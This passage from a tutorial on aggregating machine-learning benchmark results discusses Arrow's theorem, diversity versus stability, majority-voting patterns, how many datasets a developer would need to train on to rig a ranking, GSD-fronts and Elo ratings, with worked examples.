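| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.6 | – |

Q leads when all three methods are in the comparison. Removing R, which is last overall, puts P ahead, although P and Q have the same scores as before. R had come between them on D4 and D5, P's two losses, which put P two places behind Q instead of one.

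This also happens with real results. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and length of output. On high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 moved Claude 3 Opus to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

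Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. The mean also uses the size of the scores, so if the scale is fixed, removing a method never changes the order of the others. However, averaging requires scores that are comparable across datasets. Majority voting between pairs of methods also satisfies independence, but it can produce cycles.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, applied this theory to 18 benchmarks. They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the ranking of the models. With D tasks and M models:

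diversity = 1 − 12 × (sum of squared deviations of the models' rank totals from their average) / [D² × (M³ − M)]

Diversity is 0 if every task gives the same ranking and close to 1 if the rankings look random. In the running example, the rank totals are 8 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C, so the diversity is 0.75.

They then searched for changes that should not matter but would disturb the overall ranking as much as possible. For benchmarks that rank by mean score, they added random errors to the correct answers of some tasks. For those that rank by win rate, they added weaker models. More diverse benchmarks were less stable, and the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96 for mean-score benchmarks and 0.61 for win-rate benchmarks. On over half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models could move one of the leading models by at least half the length of the leaders' ranking.

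These are worst cases, so ordinary changes would usually have smaller effects. Random errors also shrink the differences between models on a task, which has the same effect on the mean as giving that task less weight. The result for mean scores therefore means that weights matter more when tasks rank models differently. If all tasks gave the same ranking, the weights would hardly matter, but most of the tasks would be redundant.

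### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every combination of rankings, but real results may follow patterns that rule out cycles. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three such patterns, with metrics as the voters:

- **Single-peaked:** The models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has a favorite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Model size might provide such a line if speed favors small models and accuracy favors larger ones.
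- **Group-separable:** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups that no metric mixes. Each metric places one whole group above the other.
- **Nearly unanimous:** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

If one of these patterns holds, majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. For the first two patterns, this also requires an odd number of metrics. On questions about human aging, for example, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and another version of GPT-4 did best on output length. The results were still single-peaked, and the GPT-4 version that did best on output length beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

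For their main test, Gordienko and colleagues used results from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* and combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics. In 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held on all 57 subjects.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of metrics. The results were single-peaked on every subject in 99% of combinations when all the metrics measured accuracy, but in only 33% when speed or output length was included. The 99% is unsurprising, because the four accuracy metrics differ only in how closely an answer must match the correct one.

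The patterns are sufficient but not necessary, so majority voting often works without them. The table uses three metrics per benchmark. For HELM, the percentages are of combinations of a subject and a set of models. The other two benchmarks compare six or seven classifiers, and their percentages are of datasets.

| Benchmark | Metrics | At least one pattern holds | Complete, consistent ranking | One method beats all others |
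|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Accuracy, speed, output length | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | Accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | Accuracy, training time, prediction time | 5% | 50% | 76% |

Most of the HELM comparisons involved only three to five models, which makes cycles less likely. Random rankings avoid a cycle 94% of the time with three models and three metrics, but only 14% of the time with nine models. The HELM results with nine models avoid one 80% of the time, so the real rankings have some structure. Public leaderboards often have far more than nine models.

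If majority voting doesn't produce a ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model beats all the others. If none does, they suggest finding the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group, then choosing within it by what matters most to the user. This narrowed the choice on 18 of the 19 OpenML datasets that had no overall winner.

### What it takes to rig a ranking

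A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's own data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many of the datasets the developer would need to train on to put the model in first place. It assumes that training on a dataset gives the model a perfect score there and changes nothing else.

When models are ranked by mean score, the best strategy is to train on the datasets where the model has the most room to improve. In the running example, C's mean is 0.2275 below the leaders', so C needs another 0.91 in total across the four datasets to catch up. C scores 0.30 on three of them. Training on one of those three adds 0.70, which is too little, but training on two adds 1.40, which is enough to pass the leaders.

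The study applied the calculation to 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need:

| Ranking rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

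The win rate is the hardest to rig for a typical model because a huge gain on one dataset counts for no more than a narrow first place. The model has to overtake its rivals on most of the datasets. The median requires gains on only about half of them, since the lower scores don't affect it.

A typical model is far from the top, though, and a developer with a strong model has more reason to cheat. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place under the mean by cheating on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.49% under the win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap, so it isn't clear which of those rules protects better against cheating by models that are already competitive.

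*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* also proves that finding the set of datasets that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard under the win rate, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because standard optimization software can solve cases the size of real benchmarks exactly. However, assuming that cheating produces perfect scores makes it look easier than it is, because leaked data may improve a score only partly and can make the model worse at other tasks.

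Resistance to rigging is only one consideration in choosing a ranking method. HELM originally ranked models by win rate because its tests used different metrics. A newer version, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score in 2025 because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

A partial order ranks one method above another only when the results clearly support it, and leaves other pairs unranked. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) builds a partial order from generalized stochastic dominance (GSD), which extends stochastic dominance to several metrics. One method dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every way of valuing results that is consistent with the metrics, and higher under at least one. The GSD-front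 contains the methods that no other method dominates.

The researcher has to say for which metrics the size of a difference is meaningful, as it usually is for accuracy. Running time depends on the computer, so Jansen and colleagues use only ordered categories for it, such as "slow" and "fast". The researcher doesn't have to choose weights for accuracy and time.

Their example includes these two classifiers:

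| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Second classifier | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Neither classifier is at least as good as the other on every dataset, so neither dominates and both are on the Pareto front. GSD compares the two collections of results regardless of which dataset each came from. The fast results are the same for both, and the slow ones are 0.75 and 0.96 for the first classifier and 0.75 and 0.99 for the second. The second therefore dominates under GSD, and only it is on the GSD-front. That is the right answer for someone whose next dataset is equally likely to resemble any of the four, but the first classifier is still the better choice for someone with data like Dataset 4.

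Jansen and colleagues also provide a test of whether a method belongs on the front. For each rival, the null hypothesis is that the rival dominates the method. A permutation test compares the observed results with results from random reshuffling. The method is significantly on the front only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every rival.

The test assumes that the datasets are independent random draws from the population of interest, an assumption few benchmarks meet. Jansen and colleagues therefore calculate how many datasets could come from another source without changing the conclusion.

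They compared seven classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. All seven were on the Pareto front, but only random forests, a single decision tree and nearest neighbors were on the GSD-front. The single tree dominated support vector machines in this sample. The test still showed that support vector machines were on the GSD-front when compared with only four of the other six classifiers, and this conclusion would have held even if about seven of the 80 datasets had been unrepresentative.

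In a second study with 62 datasets, the test couldn't rule out that existing methods dominated a newly proposed classifier, though this doesn't prove that they did. The method is useful for checking whether a new classifier might improve on existing ones, but the front often contains several classifiers, so it may not show which one to use. In the running example, a partial order based on the R² distributions would leave A, B and C unranked.

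### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, originally designed for chess, turn wins and losses into a numerical scale. *TabArena* uses them for machine-learning methods, and a tutorial for evaluma explains how. Each pair of methods plays one match per dataset, which the method with the better score wins. A tie counts as half a win for each. The researcher then finds the ratings that best fit the results under this formula:

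probability that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of Y − rating of X)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Only differences in rating matter, so researchers often fix one method at 1,000.

The formula assumes that one number per method explains all the results, which leaves no room for cycles or specialists. In the tutorial's invented benchmark, Model A has the highest mean but loses to each rival on five of the seven datasets:

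| | Mean score | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.633 | 842 |
| Model B | 0.539 | 1312 |
| Model C | 0.457 | 1037 |
| Model D | 0.381 | 808 |

According to these ratings, Model B should beat Model A 94% of the time, but it did so only 71% of the time. The ratings also make Model A a slight favorite over Model D, with a 55% chance, although Model D beat Model A just as often. Readers should therefore look at the table of pairwise results alongside the ratings.

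When every pair meets equally often, Elo gives the same order as the overall win rate, so it also violates independence. In the example with P, Q and R, Elo ranks Q first when R is included and P first when R is left out.

Elo intervals can become extremely wide when a method rarely loses. Model B's interval runs from 1151 to 2771. Model B lost only twice, both times to Model A, and a bootstrap that resamples the six matches on each dataset leaves out both losses about 11% of the time. A model with no losses has no finite best-fitting rating, which probably explains the high upper limit.

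These problems matter less when methods differ consistently. For the 14 image models in GeoBenchV2, evaluma's rankings by Elo and by interquartile mean differ only in the order of the top four and of the last two. The top four have interquartile means within 0.006 of each other, so someone who needs a good default could pick any of them.

### Choosing a summary by purpose

The best ranking rule depends on what the ranking is for. In the running example, each purpose leads to a different choice:

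| Purpose | Suitable summary | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Default for unknown data | Mean on a fixed scale, or the share of runs that reach a required score | A if the required R² is 0.5, B if it is 0.8 |
| Specialist for known data | Results on similar datasets | C for data like D3, B for data like D4 |
| Protection against bad results | Mean of the worst quarter of runs, and the lowest dataset mean | A |
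| Measuring progress | Mean or optimality gap on fixed datasets, with a fixed scale | A and B tie on the mean |

A user who can retrain several times should choose a default by the expected best score from that many runs. Average rank and Elo are suitable for choosing a default only when the scores have no common scale or the size of a win doesn't matter.

The choice of a specialist should rest on several similar datasets where possible, not on D3 alone.

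No benchmark can guarantee worst-case performance. A had no bad runs in twenty, but someone who needs to rule out rare failures has to run many more tests, preferably on datasets chosen for their difficulty.

To measure progress, researchers need a scale that doesn't depend on which methods are being compared. Ranks can't show whether a whole field has improved. If every method gained 0.1 in R² on every dataset, ranks, win rates and Elo ratings would stay the same, while the mean R² would rise by 0.1.
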